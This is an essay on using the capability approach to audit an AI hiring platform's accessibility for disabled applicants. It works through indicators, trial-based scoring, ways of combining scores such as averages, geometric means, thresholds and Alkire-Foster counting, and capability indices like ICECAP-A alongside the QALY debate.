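Capability theorists disagree about who should choose which capabilities count. Sen has repeatedly declined to endorse a list and wants the people affected to decide democratically. Nussbaum offers ten central capabilities, including bodily health, affiliation and play, which people can adapt to local conditions. Anderson would count whatever people need to function as equal citizens in a democracy.

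For a single platform, discussion works best with a list to prompt it. Suppose the auditor brings together twenty past applicants with various disabilities. They choose Lundgard's two examples, completing the test and reaching a human recruiter, and add obtaining an accommodation. Nobody mentions challenging a rejection, perhaps because no employer has given any of them a reason for one. The auditor then shows them Nussbaum's list, which includes practical reason (the ability to reflect on and plan one's life) and control over one's environment. Lundgard points out that an unexplained rejection makes it hard to plan the next application, and that people have less control when they can't contest a decision. The group adds contesting a decision as a fourth capability.

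The list is a useful prompt because people tend to attach less importance to opportunities they have never had. But it could also steer the group towards a philosopher's priorities, so the auditor should introduce it only after people have made their own suggestions.

The company has more power than the applicants in this process because it pays for the meetings, decides whom to invite and can ignore the result. Lundgard acknowledges the danger of "participatory theater" and reports the philosopher Ingrid Robeyns's reply that the capability approach is only a framework and can incorporate theories about unequal power. This is true, but the framework doesn't require a company to consider power. An auditor can do more by appointing an outside chair, paying the participants and publishing their disagreements with the company.

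Voting is risky too. If eighteen of the twenty participants can use a mouse, a majority might drop keyboard access to save money, although the other two can't apply without it. Lundgard says that a democratic process should be sensitive to minority interests and need not mean majority rule. One way to achieve this is to let any participant add a capability but no one remove one, though this makes the list longer.

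Critics also object that building a capability measure is expensive. Lundgard replies that the machine learning industry is rich enough to pay. This is convincing for a company that sells one platform to hundreds of employers, since it can do the work once for all of them. It is less convincing for a small charity that built its own screening tool.

### Broad and narrow descriptions

The wording of a capability can bring back the fault of treating typical bodies as the norm, as Nussbaum's early reliance on the five senses did. A broader description avoids this, such as "moving from place to place" instead of "walking". On the platform, "being able to click through the test in thirty minutes" describes how sighted people take the test, so a better wording is "being able to show an employer what one can do", which leaves the method open.

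But a broad description may ask for too little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that describing a capability broadly amounts to *levelling down*, or lowering the standard until people meet it. If someone who can't walk counts as mobile because she has a wheelchair, justice doesn't require anyone to treat the impairment that stops her walking. The company could likewise argue that it needn't repair the web page because blind applicants can have a telephone interview.

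Defenders of broad descriptions can accept the conclusion about walking by arguing that people are owed the ability to get about. They needn't accept the company's argument, because the telephone interview may be a worse opportunity. It might take three weeks to arrange, or reveal the applicant's disability to the employer. The encyclopedia similarly suggests that a restaurant that lets wheelchair users in only through the service entrance may treat them as second-class customers. The political philosopher Jonathan Wolff generally prefers to change shared surroundings, which singles nobody out as needing help and still works if a person's abilities suddenly change. An auditor should therefore describe the capability broadly but check whether each way of exercising it is as quick, private and respectful as the usual one.

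Sometimes no available technology can give a person the capability. A standard that everyone must reach then seems to require either the impossible or levelling down. According to the encyclopedia, Jessica Begon and others reply that justice can require opportunities that nobody can yet provide. On this view, an audit should keep the capability on the list and its score at 0 even when the developers have no remedy.

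### Resources, achievements and opportunities

Lundgard's process has a weakness that Murphy and Gardoni (2010) had already identified in similar measures in *Assessing capability instead of achieved functionings in risk analysis*. The United Nations' Human Development Index and their own index of natural disaster damage are both built by choosing capabilities, finding indicators, scaling them and combining the results. Murphy and Gardoni argue that both indices record achieved functionings, although they are meant to measure capabilities.

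The indicators that Lundgard suggests for a hiring platform have the same problem. The indicator for completing the test is whether a user "files the test without reporting difficulties". This is an achieved functioning, and it counts everyone who submits the test without complaining as a success. The indicator for reaching a human is whether the platform has customer support, which is a resource. A telephone line doesn't help a deaf applicant who can't use the telephone, so this indicator ignores conversion in the way that capability theorists criticise. Lundgard offers both only as hypothetical examples, but they show how easily a capability measure can repeat the fault.

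For each of the four capabilities, an auditor could record any of three things:

| Capability | Resource | Achieved functioning | Evidence of real opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the test | The platform sent a link | The applicant submitted the test | People who try to submit it, using their own equipment, succeed |
| Obtain an accommodation | The website has a request form | An applicant received an accommodation | People who ask get a usable alternative before the vacancy closes |
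| Reach a human | The website gives a telephone number | An applicant spoke to a recruiter | People who try reach someone with the power to help, by a method they can use |
| Contest a decision | The company has an appeals policy | An applicant appealed | People given a mistaken rejection can learn the reason and have a person review it |

The evidence in the last column comes mainly from trials, in which the auditor asks people to attempt each task. A trial removes most of the doubt about whether the testers wanted to do the task. It may also make the platform look better than it is, because the testers are paid and lose nothing by saying they are disabled. A real applicant may decide not to request an accommodation for fear that the employer will reject her. That fear is a social conversion factor, and the auditor can learn about it only from real applicants.

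Opportunities can also shrink without any change in what people do. Murphy and Gardoni describe a commuter who can get to work by routes A, B and C and always takes A. If a disaster closes C, she still takes A, but she has less freedom. If the platform closes its telephone line, applicants who use email will notice no difference, but someone who can't type may have lost her only way of reaching a recruiter. The auditor should therefore count both the methods that work and the people who get through.

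Murphy and Gardoni add that people can't always combine opportunities they have separately. They quote an example from Robeyns in which either of two parents could take a demanding job, but not both while their children are small. On the platform, if an accommodation took ten days to arrange and the vacancy closed after seven, an applicant could get the accommodation or meet the deadline, but not both. To find such conflicts, the auditor needs some testers to go through the whole application in order.

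### Declined or prevented

Capability theorists often compare a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Neither is eating, but only the first has chosen not to (Ratti and Graves 2025, *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*). Similarly, an unfinished test in the platform's server logs could mean that the person chose to stop or that they were unable to continue.

*Agent-based Modeling meets the Capability Approach for Human Development* (Aguilera, Osman and Curto, 2025) makes this distinction in a proposed computer simulation of homelessness policy. In the model, conversion factors determine whether a person can do something, and *choice factors*, such as her needs and values, determine whether she does it. Someone might not cycle to work because the roads are covered in snow, or because she prefers to walk. Each action is impossible for a person, possible but not taken, or taken. An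 auditor who wants to sort unfinished tests in this way needs evidence about people's motives as well as about the page.

Motives are easiest to infer when nearly everyone would do a thing if they could. Murphy and Gardoni call such functionings *basic* and give the example of having shelter after a disaster. Finishing a test for a job one has applied for comes close to this. Suppose that 90% of sighted applicants who open the test submit it, and that all of them could have done so. Then 10% left by choice. Of 50 applicants who have told the platform that they use screen readers, 5 submit the test. If they would also leave by choice 10% of the time, then

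share able to submit = share who submitted / (1 − share who leave by choice) = 0.10 / 0.90 ≈ 0.11

The assumption about choice may be wrong. Someone who has struggled with many job sites might leave at the first unlabeled button, before finding out whether she could have finished. The auditor can check by sending an accessible version to the 45 people who left. If 30 complete it, the original page probably stopped most of those 30 from finishing. The other 15 are harder to classify, since some may have found jobs in the meantime.

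This inference works badly for contesting a decision, because many people who could appeal would rather apply elsewhere. For non-basic functionings like this one, Murphy and Gardoni propose looking at what people in similar circumstances achieve. The average indicates the quality of their options, and a large standard deviation suggests that they are free to choose among many. (For basic functionings, a large standard deviation is a bad sign, because it means that some people are going without.)

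The spread of choices within a group is weak evidence of freedom on the platform. If some blind applicants appeal and others don't, the ones who appeal may simply have lawyers. The method also needs a group broad enough to contain variety but narrow enough that its members are in similar circumstances, and a deafblind applicant may have nobody to be grouped with. A trial is better here too, with the auditor sending testers a mistaken rejection and asking them to get it reviewed.

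### People who say they are satisfied

Suppose a blind tester takes twice as long as everyone else but still gives the platform four stars out of five, because most job sites are worse. She may have an *adaptive preference*, a preference formed by adjusting to poor treatment or limited options. An auditor who uses only her rating will miss the barrier.

Discounting what the tester says is also risky. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people often give disabled people's testimony less credit than it deserves, for instance by assuming that a woman who is proud of her disability doesn't know what she is missing. According to the encyclopedia, there is no reason to think disabled people are unusually irrational in forming their preferences. Anyone may adapt to unjust treatment, which disabled people often face. An auditor who corrected only disabled testers' ratings would repeat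 the prejudice.

The auditor can avoid much of the difficulty by asking testers what happened before asking how they felt about it. A tester can report whether she submitted the test, how long it took and whether anybody helped her. She can then try an accessible version and rate the original again. If her rating falls from four stars to two, she has corrected it herself. If it stays at four, the auditor should report it unchanged, alongside the time she took.

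### Scoring from 0 to 1

The auditor asks twenty people who use screen readers and twenty sighted people who use a mouse to attempt the tasks. The simplest score is the share who succeed:

| Capability | What counts as success | Screen reader users | Sighted testers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete the test | Submits it unaided within the time limit | 2 / 20 = 0.10 | 19 / 20 = 0.95 |
| Obtain an accommodation | Receives a usable alternative before the vacancy closes | 8 / 20 = 0.40 | Not needed |
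| Reach a human | Gets a reply within two working days from someone who can help | 18 / 20 = 0.90 | 19 / 20 = 0.95 |
| Contest a decision | Learns the reason for a mistaken rejection and gets a person to review it | 15 / 20 = 0.75 | 16 / 20 = 0.80 |

The score of 0.10 for completing the test is close to the 0.11 estimated from real applicants, which makes both more believable. The score is still imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.32. The entry for sighted testers should stay blank, because a zero would suggest that the platform had refused them something.

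These scores describe groups, and a person's own capability may differ from her group's score. Two of the twenty screen reader users could complete the test and eighteen couldn't, so the group's score of one tenth doesn't describe any one of them.

Some indicators, such as the time a task takes, need a scale. The usual formula is

score = (value − worst value) / (best value − worst value)

Suppose the auditor sets the best time at 25 minutes, the sighted average, and the worst at 60. A blind tester who takes 45 minutes scores (45 − 60) / (25 − 60) ≈ 0.43. A full score requires matching the sighted average, though nobody has shown that the job demands that pace. If the employer would accept an hour for the same problems, everyone who finishes within an hour should score 1. The choice of endpoints can therefore penalise people for reading differently, even when the capability is well described.

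### Checking what the designers took for granted

Ratti and Graves propose an audit that can begin before any trial. They ask which conversion factors the developers assume users will have, and how the developers' data and design choices account for them. Their best example is an algorithm that American health organisations used to identify high-risk patients. It treated past spending on health care as a proxy for medical need. Spending reflects need only among people who have access to care, and the algorithm rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients.

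In the audit that Ratti and Graves propose, developers first document how they built the system. Software then flags passages that concern conversion factors, and ethicists or social scientists inside the company study these passages before discussing possible changes with the developers. Ratti and Graves imagine a company that uses AI to choose which diabetic patients will receive healthy meals. Its developers might assume that every patient has a freezer and a microwave, but homeless patients would not. The designers of the hiring platform might have assumed that applicants can see a countdown clock, use a mouse and concentrate for half an hour without a break.

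This approach can explain a low capability score early enough to prevent harm. It doesn't show how many people are affected, and it relies on what the developers wrote down. If they never thought about screen readers, their documents may not mention them, and the software will have nothing to flag. The auditor could use the list of assumptions to decide whom to recruit for the trials, then ask the testers what the list leaves out.

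Gajane and Pechenizkiy (2017), in *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning*, had earlier suggested "equality of capability of functioning" as a definition of fairness for predictive models. It would require compensating people for their unequal ability to turn opportunities into functionings, whether the causes were natural or social. They gave no formula and called on other researchers to find one. They expected the main difficulties to be deciding which capabilities are valuable and collecting enough information about people.

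Lundgard's process makes both more manageable because the people affected choose the capabilities, and an auditor of one platform needs to know only whether applicants can do four things. The resulting measure can be used to evaluate a system, but it doesn't provide a rule that a model could use to score applicants. In that sense, the problem that Gajane and Pechenizkiy set is still open.

### CARE and twelve people looking for health information

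Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) carried out a capability evaluation with real users in *CARE* (Capability Approach for Reproductive Equity). They studied technology that people use to find information about contraception, pregnancy and sexual health.

The framework has two lenses. The *Normative Design Lens* works backwards from the wellbeing that a tool should support to the functionings, capabilities, conversion factors and resources it requires. The *Evaluation Lens* works in the opposite direction, from an existing tool to what people can do with it.

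The researchers chose what to test from 369 common questions, with answers checked by experts, on the birth control website Bedsider. They sorted the questions into 11 categories and matched each category with capabilities from Nussbaum's list. They then picked one question from each of four categories that together covered all the capabilities they were using. One of the four questions was "Does birth control cause depression?"

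Twelve people aged 18 to 62 took part, three for each question. Each person researched one question using three tools, spending up to ten minutes with each one. The tools were Google Search, ChatGPT running GPT-4o mini, and Layla's Got You, a chatbot that gives fixed replies to keywords. Participants shared their screens over Zoom, assessed each tool against the relevant capabilities and answered questions about it. The researchers then looked for themes in the transcripts.

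The main finding was that the same feature could help one person and hinder another. Google's list of separate sources gave one participant a sense of control, but another found it "too much effort to understand". ChatGPT's confident answers were easy to act on but discouraged some people from checking them. When Layla's Got You told people to see a doctor, one participant trusted it more, while another pointed out that the advice is useless to someone who needs an answer during sex.

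Zhong and colleagues argue that standard measures would miss these differences because they average over users. This is plausible, but they don't test it. They say all three tools would pass conventional standards of usability and accuracy but report no scores for either. One participant said that Layla's Got You was stuck "in a cycle of the same answer", a problem that an ordinary usability test would probably have caught.

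A study this small can show that opposite effects occur, because that takes only two people, but it can't show how common they are or who is likely to experience them. The researchers attribute one participant's scepticism about ChatGPT to unfamiliarity with AI, and that person did give the lowest rating for AI literacy. But they were also the only non-binary participant, and they described distrusting medical institutions because of transphobia. Data from one person can't separate these two explanations. Rarer barriers may also not have appeared. If a problem affects one user in ten, the chance that none of twelve randomly chosen users has it is 0.9 to the power of 12, or about 28%.

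The study also faces the difficulty that Murphy and Gardoni describe, because it records what people did and said in an hour-long session, not whether they could later get contraception or see a doctor. The researchers acknowledge that participants were highly educated and that sharing a screen may have discouraged some searches. They don't report whether anyone was disabled, and the format would have excluded people who can't use Zoom.

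An auditor of the hiring platform can still borrow much from CARE. She can start with the questions applicants actually ask, have the same person try several ways of applying, and report each person's results before calculating any average. She shouldn't take the framework's success with twelve people as evidence that it would find the barriers on a hiring platform.

### Putting a price on conversion

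Economists can estimate how much more income a household with a disabled member needs to live as well as other households. Zaidi and Burchardt (2003), in *Comparing incomes when needs differ*, call this the standard-of-living method. It rests on Sen's point that people convert income into wellbeing at different rates. The method adjusts income for disability, much as statisticians already adjust it for household size because a family of five needs more than a person living alone.

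Researchers measure each household's living standard, for instance by asking whether it can make ends meet or which durable goods it owns, as *Estimating the extra costs of disability* explains. They then use regression, a statistical technique that estimates how an outcome varies with several factors at once. In its simplest form the equation is

*S* = *a* ln(*Y*) + *bD*

Here *S* is the living standard, *Y* is income, and *D* is 1 if the household has a disabled member and 0 if it doesn't. The logarithm means that an extra £1,000 makes more difference to a poor household than to a rich one. The coefficient *a* measures how strongly living standards rise with income, and *b* is negative if households with a disabled member have a lower living standard than others on the same income. Real studies also control for other differences between households.

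To find the extra cost, set the two living standards equal. If a household without a disabled member has income *Y*₀, a disabled household needs the income *Y*₁ for which

*a* ln(*Y*₁) + *b* = *a* ln(*Y*₀)

so that

*Y*₁ / *Y*₀ = exp(−*b* / *a*)

With *a* = 0.5 and *b* = −0.1, the ratio is exp(0.2), or about 1.22. A disabled household would need roughly £24,400 to live as well as another household does on £20,000.

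The method has an advantage over asking disabled people what they spend. Zaidi and Burchardt point out that people find it hard to say what their heating would cost if they weren't disabled, and that poor people can't spend money they don't have, however great their needs. The answers also depend on whom researchers ask. In 2001 prices, a large British survey from 1985 found average costs of about £7 to £21 a week, depending on the severity of the disability, while a campaigning organisation's 1988 survey of its members found £81.

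The National Disability Institute (2020) uses the standard-of-living method to estimate that an American household with a disabled member needs an extra $17,690 a year. Many means-tested benefits don't account for these costs, so officials may refuse help to people who seem to have enough money. The estimate is therefore useful for correcting Rawls's use of income, and anyone can check the arithmetic.

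It leaves out a great deal, however. Using a single value of *D* assumes that a deaf man and a woman with severe arthritis have the same extra costs, although Iriss' *Disability and extra living costs* (2022) stresses that costs vary widely in amount and type. Zaidi and Burchardt's estimates exclude the earnings that disabled people lose and those that relatives give up to care for them. The result also depends on how researchers measure living standards, so Blavet's *How Can the Additional Cost Due to Disability Be Taken Into Account* (2024) compares two indicators for French households. An indicator based on possessions would rate two families equally if they owned the same things, even if the disabled member of one could never leave the house.

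Most seriously, the equation omits barriers that money can't remove, such as an employer's prejudice or an unusable web page. It uses the same *a* for everyone, which implies that a disabled household can always catch up if its income rises enough.

An auditor could adapt the equation to the hiring platform by replacing income with the minutes allowed for the test. With the same coefficients, a blind applicant would need about 37 minutes to do as well as a sighted applicant does in 30. This might be a reasonable way to set extra time if the page is slow but usable. But if the submit button doesn't respond to her keyboard, *a* is zero for her, and extra time won't raise her score.

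## Combining capability scores without hiding exclusion

After an auditor has scored the hiring platform on four separate capabilities, a manager will probably want a single number. Combining the scores can hide much of the information in them, because a high score for customer support may offset a low score for a test that blind people can't finish.

### Averages

Suppose the company responds to the first trials by opening a support desk for blind applicants. The desk answers calls quickly, helps people appeal and grants nearly every request for extra time. But the company doesn't repair the submit button, so most screen reader users still can't submit the test, however long they have. Sighted applicants use the ordinary support line, which is now slower because some of its staff moved to the new desk.

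The auditor repeats the trials with 100 people in each group. This time she asks the sighted testers to request extra time too, as someone with dyslexia might.

| Capability | Sighted testers | Screen reader users |
|---|---|---|
| Complete the test | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Obtain an accommodation | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Reach a human | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Contest a decision | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Plain average | 0.65 | 0.675 |

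The average ranks screen reader users as slightly better off, although nine in ten of them can't submit the test. Critics of Rawls's index complain that plenty of one good can hide the lack of another, and the auditor has made the same mistake by averaging capability scores.

Lundgard describes unweighted averaging as the most basic way to combine scores, and argues that the result doesn't reduce to any one indicator because all of them count equally. In this case, that equal weighting is the problem. Lundgard's next step is to redesign the system until everyone reaches a baseline. But if the company set the baseline at 0.6 and applied it to the averages, both groups would already meet it.

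The auditor could give more weight to completing the test. Call that weight *w*, and share the rest equally among the other three capabilities. Sighted testers lead by 0.8 on the test, and screen reader users lead by 0.3 on everything else, so the two groups tie when

0.8 × *w* = 0.3 × (1 − *w*)

which gives *w* = 0.3 / 1.1, or about 0.27. Above that, sighted testers rank as better off. Equal weighting sets *w* at 0.25, so a small change in one weight reverses the ranking. Equal weights may look neutral, but an auditor who uses them is judging that being able to submit the test matters no more than being able to appeal.

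The weight also depends on the length of the list. A rule that lets participants add capabilities but not remove them is meant to protect minorities. But if participants add four more kinds of support, equal weighting reduces the test's share to 0.125 and makes the exclusion of minorities harder to see.

### Geometric means

Multiplying the four scores and taking the fourth root gives the *geometric mean*, which a single low score pulls down much further:

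sighted testers: (0.9 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.5)^(1/4) ≈ 0.63

screen reader users: (0.1 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.8)^(1/4) ≈ 0.50

This ranking is more sensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some capabilities are complementary, meaning that the value of one depends on having another. Other capabilities are worth very little to someone with no food, for example. Similarly, being able to reach a recruiter is worth less to an applicant who can't submit the test.

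The choice of formula matters more when the company uses the combined score as a target. Suppose it can afford either to raise screen reader users' score for contesting decisions from 0.8 to 1, or to raise their score for completing the test from 0.1 to 0.2. An optimiser is a program that searches for the option with the highest score. If it used the plain average, it would choose better appeals, which would raise the average by 0.05, compared with 0.025 for the test. If it used the geometric mean, it would choose the test, which would raise the score to 0.60, compared with 0.53 for better appeals.

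But the geometric mean still lets high scores make up for a low one. If a quarter of screen reader users could submit the test, the two groups would tie even though the other three quarters were still shut out. If none could submit it, their combined score would be zero, and the company could not raise it by improving support. The geometric mean is also very sensitive to errors in the lowest score. In the earlier trial with twenty screen reader users, the confidence interval for completing the test ran from about 0.01 to 0.32. With the other three scores as they are now, that range would put the geometric mean anywhere from 0.28 to 0.67.

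### A threshold for each capability

The auditor could instead keep the scores separate and set a minimum for each. If every minimum is 0.7, screen reader users fall short on completing the test and sighted testers fall short on the other three capabilities. A regulator can then order the company to repair the page and hire more people for the ordinary support line, without deciding which group is worse off. An optimiser can search for the cheapest design that meets all eight requirements.

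This fits Nussbaum's view that each capability is a separate entitlement, so a government can't make up for the loss of one by providing more of another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of taking away disabled people's right to vote and offering them better leisure activities instead. Even if this made them happier, they would still have lost something they were owed.

The auditor gives up information about the size of each failure. Scores of 0.1 and 0.69 both count as failures, and the company gets no credit for progress until a score crosses the threshold. A hurried reader may also count the failures, three for sighted testers and one for screen reader users, and reach the same ranking that the plain average gave.

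Thresholds also work poorly for competitive goods. Nussbaum observes that some entitlements, such as the vote, are adequate only if they are equal. Hiring is somewhat similar, because an applicant with just enough time to finish a test will lose to equally able people who also had time to check their answers. When assessing whether people can complete the test, the auditor should therefore compare the groups as well as check each against a minimum.

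### Ranking only when every score agrees

Under a *dominance* ordering, one group ranks above another only if it does at least as well on every capability and better on at least one. Sighted testers do better on the test and worse on everything else, so neither group ranks above the other. Dominance is therefore a partial ordering, meaning that it ranks some pairs of groups but not others.

A partial ordering can still guide decisions. If the company repairs the page and nothing else changes, the new version dominates the old one, and people can call it better without agreeing on weights. A regulator could also forbid any update that makes a group worse off on any capability, although this would sometimes block a large improvement because of a small loss elsewhere.

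The ordering becomes less useful as the list of capabilities grows. If two designs were equally likely to lead on each capability, independently of the others, one would lead on all four about one time in eight, and on all ten of a longer list one time in 512. Dominance also ignores the size of differences. A platform that every blind person could use would not outrank one that none of them could use if the first platform's helpline scored 0.89 and the second's scored 0.90.

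Partial agreement about weights can settle more cases. Participants may never agree on whether completing the test deserves a weight of 0.3 or 0.6, but sighted testers rank as better off at any weight in that range. How participants divide the remaining weight doesn't matter in this example, because screen reader users lead by the same 0.3 on each of the other three capabilities. The auditor can report that conclusion and leave the exact weight open.

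Hertweck, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Justice-Based Framework for the Analysis of Algorithmic Fairness-Utility Trade-Offs*, use a similar idea to compare fairness with an organisation's goals. They ask decision makers and the people affected questions about values, including what counts as a benefit and whether justice requires equality or the best result for the worst-off group. They use the answers to define a fairness score and plot it against the organisation's goals. They then discard any decision rule that another rule beats on one measure without doing worse on the other, and the organisation has to choose among the rest. This makes the final trade-off visible, but people must already have agreed on one measure of benefit, which on the hiring platform would mean combining the four capabilities first.

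### Counting what each person lacks

The scores so far describe groups, so they don't show whether the same people lack several capabilities at once. The economists Sabina Alkire and James Foster devised a way of measuring poverty that starts with individuals. As Alkire, Foster and colleagues explain in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis* (2015), it uses two kinds of cut-off. The researcher decides what counts as being deprived of each thing, then decides how many deprivations, weighted if necessary, make a person poor. The measure is

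*M*₀ = *H* × *A*

where *H* is the share of people who are poor and *A* is the average share of the possible deprivations that poor people have.

Suppose the auditor counts anyone who lacks at least two of the four capabilities. Among the 100 sighted testers, 15 lack all three kinds of support, 10 can neither complete the test nor contest a decision, and 5 can neither obtain an accommodation nor reach a human. That makes 30 people, who lack 2.5 capabilities on average, so

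*M*₀ = 0.30 × (2.5 / 4) = 0.30 × 0.625 = 0.1875

The method has advantages over an average. It counts only shortfalls, so an exceptionally fast reply from the helpline cannot make up for an unusable test. The figure falls whenever one of the 30 people gains a capability, whereas *H* alone would stay the same until that person lacked fewer than two. The method also works with answers such as "easily", "with difficulty" and "not at all", which have an order but no natural distances between them. Alkire and Foster (2009), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement (Revised and Updated)*, interpret the result as a measure of "unfreedom".

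However, the method can also hide the exclusion of the blind applicants. Suppose that 10 screen reader users lack all four capabilities, 10 can neither complete the test nor contest a decision, 70 lack only the ability to complete the test, and 10 lack nothing. These numbers match the group's scores. Now *H* is 0.20 and *A* is 0.75, so *M*₀ is 0.15, and screen reader users again appear better off than sighted testers. The 70 people who lack one capability don't count, because the method deliberately ignores the deprivations of anyone below the second cut-off. If the company repaired the page for all 70, *M*₀ wouldn't change, so optimising for it wouldn't favour the repair.

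Counting anyone who lacks even one capability doesn't correct the ranking. *M*₀ becomes 0.35 for sighted testers and 0.325 for screen reader users, which is 1 minus the plain average for each group. The auditor needs to change the weights too. If she gives completing the test half the total weight and counts anyone whose deprivations add up to at least half, *M*₀ is 0.14 for sighted testers and 0.52 for screen reader users.

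Such reversals occur elsewhere too. Gallegos (2017) notes that rankings based on counting measures of poverty typically depend on methodological choices. An auditor should therefore publish the weights and cut-offs, along with the results under reasonable alternatives.

A regulator should also ask for each group's figure separately. The method allows this because the overall figure is an average of the groups' figures, weighted by group size. On a platform with 1,000 sighted applicants and 10 who use screen readers, the last set of weights would give an overall figure of 0.145, barely higher than the figure for sighted applicants alone.

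### An existing index: ICECAP-A

Health economists already use a questionnaire, ICECAP-A (the ICEpop Capability Measure for Adults), to turn capabilities into a single number. It has five questions, with wording such as "I am able to" and "I can have". Researchers chose the topics by interviewing adults in the UK about what mattered in their lives. Each question has four possible answers, from no capability (level 1) to full capability (level 4).

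To set the values, Flynn, Huynh and colleagues (2013), in *Scoring the ICECAP*, had interviewers show members of the British public descriptions of imaginary lives, each with a level for all five capabilities. People picked the best and the worst thing about each life. If they often chose having no love or friendship as the worst thing, for instance, the researchers inferred that it mattered a great deal. From the choices of 413 people they calculated these values:

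| Capability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stability: feeling settled and secure | −0.001 | 0.101 | 0.192 | 0.222 |
| Attachment: love, friendship and support | −0.024 | 0.096 | 0.189 | 0.228 |
| Autonomy: being independent | 0.006 | 0.084 | 0.156 | 0.188 |
| Achievement: achieving and progressing | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.159 | 0.181 |
| Enjoyment: enjoyment and pleasure | −0.003 | 0.069 | 0.154 | 0.181 |

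A person's score is the sum of her five values and ranges from 0 for no capability to 1 for full capability. Gains at lower levels add more to the score. For example, moving from level 1 to level 2 of autonomy adds 0.078, while moving from level 3 to level 4 adds 0.032. The index therefore gives more weight to improvements for people who have least of a given capability.

But the index still lets one capability make up for another. Someone with no independence and full capability in everything else scores 0.82, which is higher than the 0.78 for someone at level 2 for autonomy and level 3 for everything else. Flynn and his co-authors acknowledge that their method couldn't estimate interactions, so the values can't reflect the possibility that losing all independence makes the other capabilities worth less.

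Evidence on how well the questionnaire works for disabled people is limited. One concern is how respondents interpret independence. According to *Are Quality-Adjusted Life Years a Good Proxy Measure of Individual Capabilities?*, the autonomy question reflects people's wish to be their own person and "not a liability to others". A woman who employs personal assistants and directs every part of her day might call herself fully independent, or she might choose a lower level because she needs help. If she chooses the lower level, the index measures her against the norm of a typical body.

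People with cognitive impairments may also find such abstract questions difficult. The review *Capability instruments in economic evaluations of health-related interventions* describes a study of patients with cognitive impairment caused by vascular disease. The patients' answers matched those given on their behalf less closely on ICECAP-O, a related questionnaire for older people, than on a standard health questionnaire. The researchers thought ICECAP-O's complexity might limit its use with people who have mild cognitive impairment. According to the review, the comparison isn't quite fair, since it is easier to see whether someone else can walk than whether they feel secure.

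ICECAP-A's results in the general population are reasonable but not outstanding. *The ICECAP-A instrument for capabilities*, a Dutch study, reports that British researchers confirmed 67 of their 97 predictions about how scores would vary, without adjusting for the number of predictions they tested. When people in Britain answered the questionnaire twice, agreement between their scores was 0.72, where 1 is perfect. An auditor of the hiring platform can copy the method of choosing topics and values, but the questions are too broad for the audit, because a blind applicant with a good job and close friends could get the maximum score of 1 even when the platform had just shut her out.

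### The dispute over quality-adjusted life years

ICECAP-A's designers wanted to measure what the *quality-adjusted life year* (QALY) leaves out. Health economists calculate QALYs by multiplying years of life by a score for health, where 1 means full health and 0 is equivalent to death. The score often comes from EQ-5D, a questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain, and anxiety or depression. Flynn and colleagues give the example of a wheelchair that leaves an older person's health unchanged but makes her far more independent. ICECAP-A could record this benefit, which an analysis based on QALYs may miss.

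Disability advocates have the more serious objection that a health service trying to buy the most QALYs could give lower priority to saving disabled people's lives. If the public gives life with a certain impairment a score of 0.6, ten more years count as 6 QALYs for someone who has it, but 10 for someone in full health. In 1992 the US government refused to approve Oregon's plan for rationing treatment under Medicaid, the health programme for people on low incomes, partly because officials thought it undervalued disabled people's lives in this way. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the programme mainly for older people, from using QALYs as a threshold for coverage.

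Defenders of QALYs reply that health services can't pay for everything, and that officials who ration care without a published measure will rely on judgements nobody can check. This is the resourcists' publicity argument applied to health care. It is a good reason to publish some measure, but it doesn't justify multiplying years of life by a score for disability.

Asking disabled people to set the scores solves only part of the problem. Many people who live with an impairment rate their lives more highly than the public expects. If they gave their lives a score of 0.9, ten more years would be worth 9 QALYs instead of 6. But the benefit of a treatment that removed the impairment would fall from 0.4 QALYs a year to 0.1, and the health service might stop paying for it. Because the same score is used to calculate both the value of extending a person's life and the benefit of treating her impairment,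 raising it increases the first and reduces the second.

ICECAP-A avoids part of the insult because a score of zero means having no capability, so nobody has to compare a disabled person's life with death. (Scores on a British social care questionnaire go down to −0.17, and *Validity and test-retest reliability of the self-completion adult social care outcomes toolkit* explains that negative values stand for lives "considered worse than being dead".) But Flynn and colleagues also propose multiplying ICECAP-A scores by time to calculate years of full capability. An official who used the result to decide whose life to extend would again count a disabled person's year as less than a full one.

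The objection is much weaker when officials use a low score as evidence of need. Under that rule, a low score gives the person with no independence a stronger claim to help. An auditor should state which of these uses a capability score is meant for before anyone builds it into a decision.

### Whose preferences should set the weights?

The public pays for health care, which is a good argument for using its preferences to decide how to spend the money. But surveys of the public leave some people out. Interviewers for the ICECAP-A study completed interviews at 52% of eligible addresses, and some of the people they couldn't interview were too ill to take part or couldn't communicate in English. Most participants were imagining a loss of capability they had never experienced.

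The philosopher Ronald Dworkin's theory has a similar weakness. He would base compensation for an impairment on how much insurance non-disabled people would buy against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the criticism that this threatens to "bake in" non-disabled people's mistaken assumptions about living with a disability.

Suppose the platform's applicants choose the weights. Ninety sighted applicants, who take finishing the test for granted, give finishing a weight of 0.2, and ten blind applicants give it 0.6. The average across all applicants is 0.24, just below the tipping point of 0.27, so the majority's weights make blind applicants appear better off. If the two groups' weights counted equally, the average would be 0.4 and the ranking would reverse.

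Some evidence suggests that people's own situation affects their priorities. In the ICECAP-A study, lonelier people put more emphasis on stability and autonomy and less on love and friendship. They may have learned to expect little from other people, or they may be alone because they already cared less about company, and a single survey can't show which. Flynn and colleagues recommend that future surveys include more people with low capability, then adjust for their overrepresentation in the analysis. The extra interviews would measure minority preferences more reliably, but after the adjustment those preferences would still count in the average only in proportion to the minority's share of the population.

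Preferences also vary between countries. Van Til, Essers and colleagues identified three groups with different priorities among 1,002 Dutch adults, compared with two in the British study. *Capability wellbeing of parents caring for children with rare diseases* scored Chinese parents' answers with values from 413 people in Britain because there were none for China. The translation it used had replaced "love/friendship" with "kindness", so the British values were for a slightly different question.

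Another proposal is to weight each capability by how much it contributes to people's satisfaction with life. This avoids a vote, but it treats capabilities as means to happiness and would give little weight to anything people have learned to live without.

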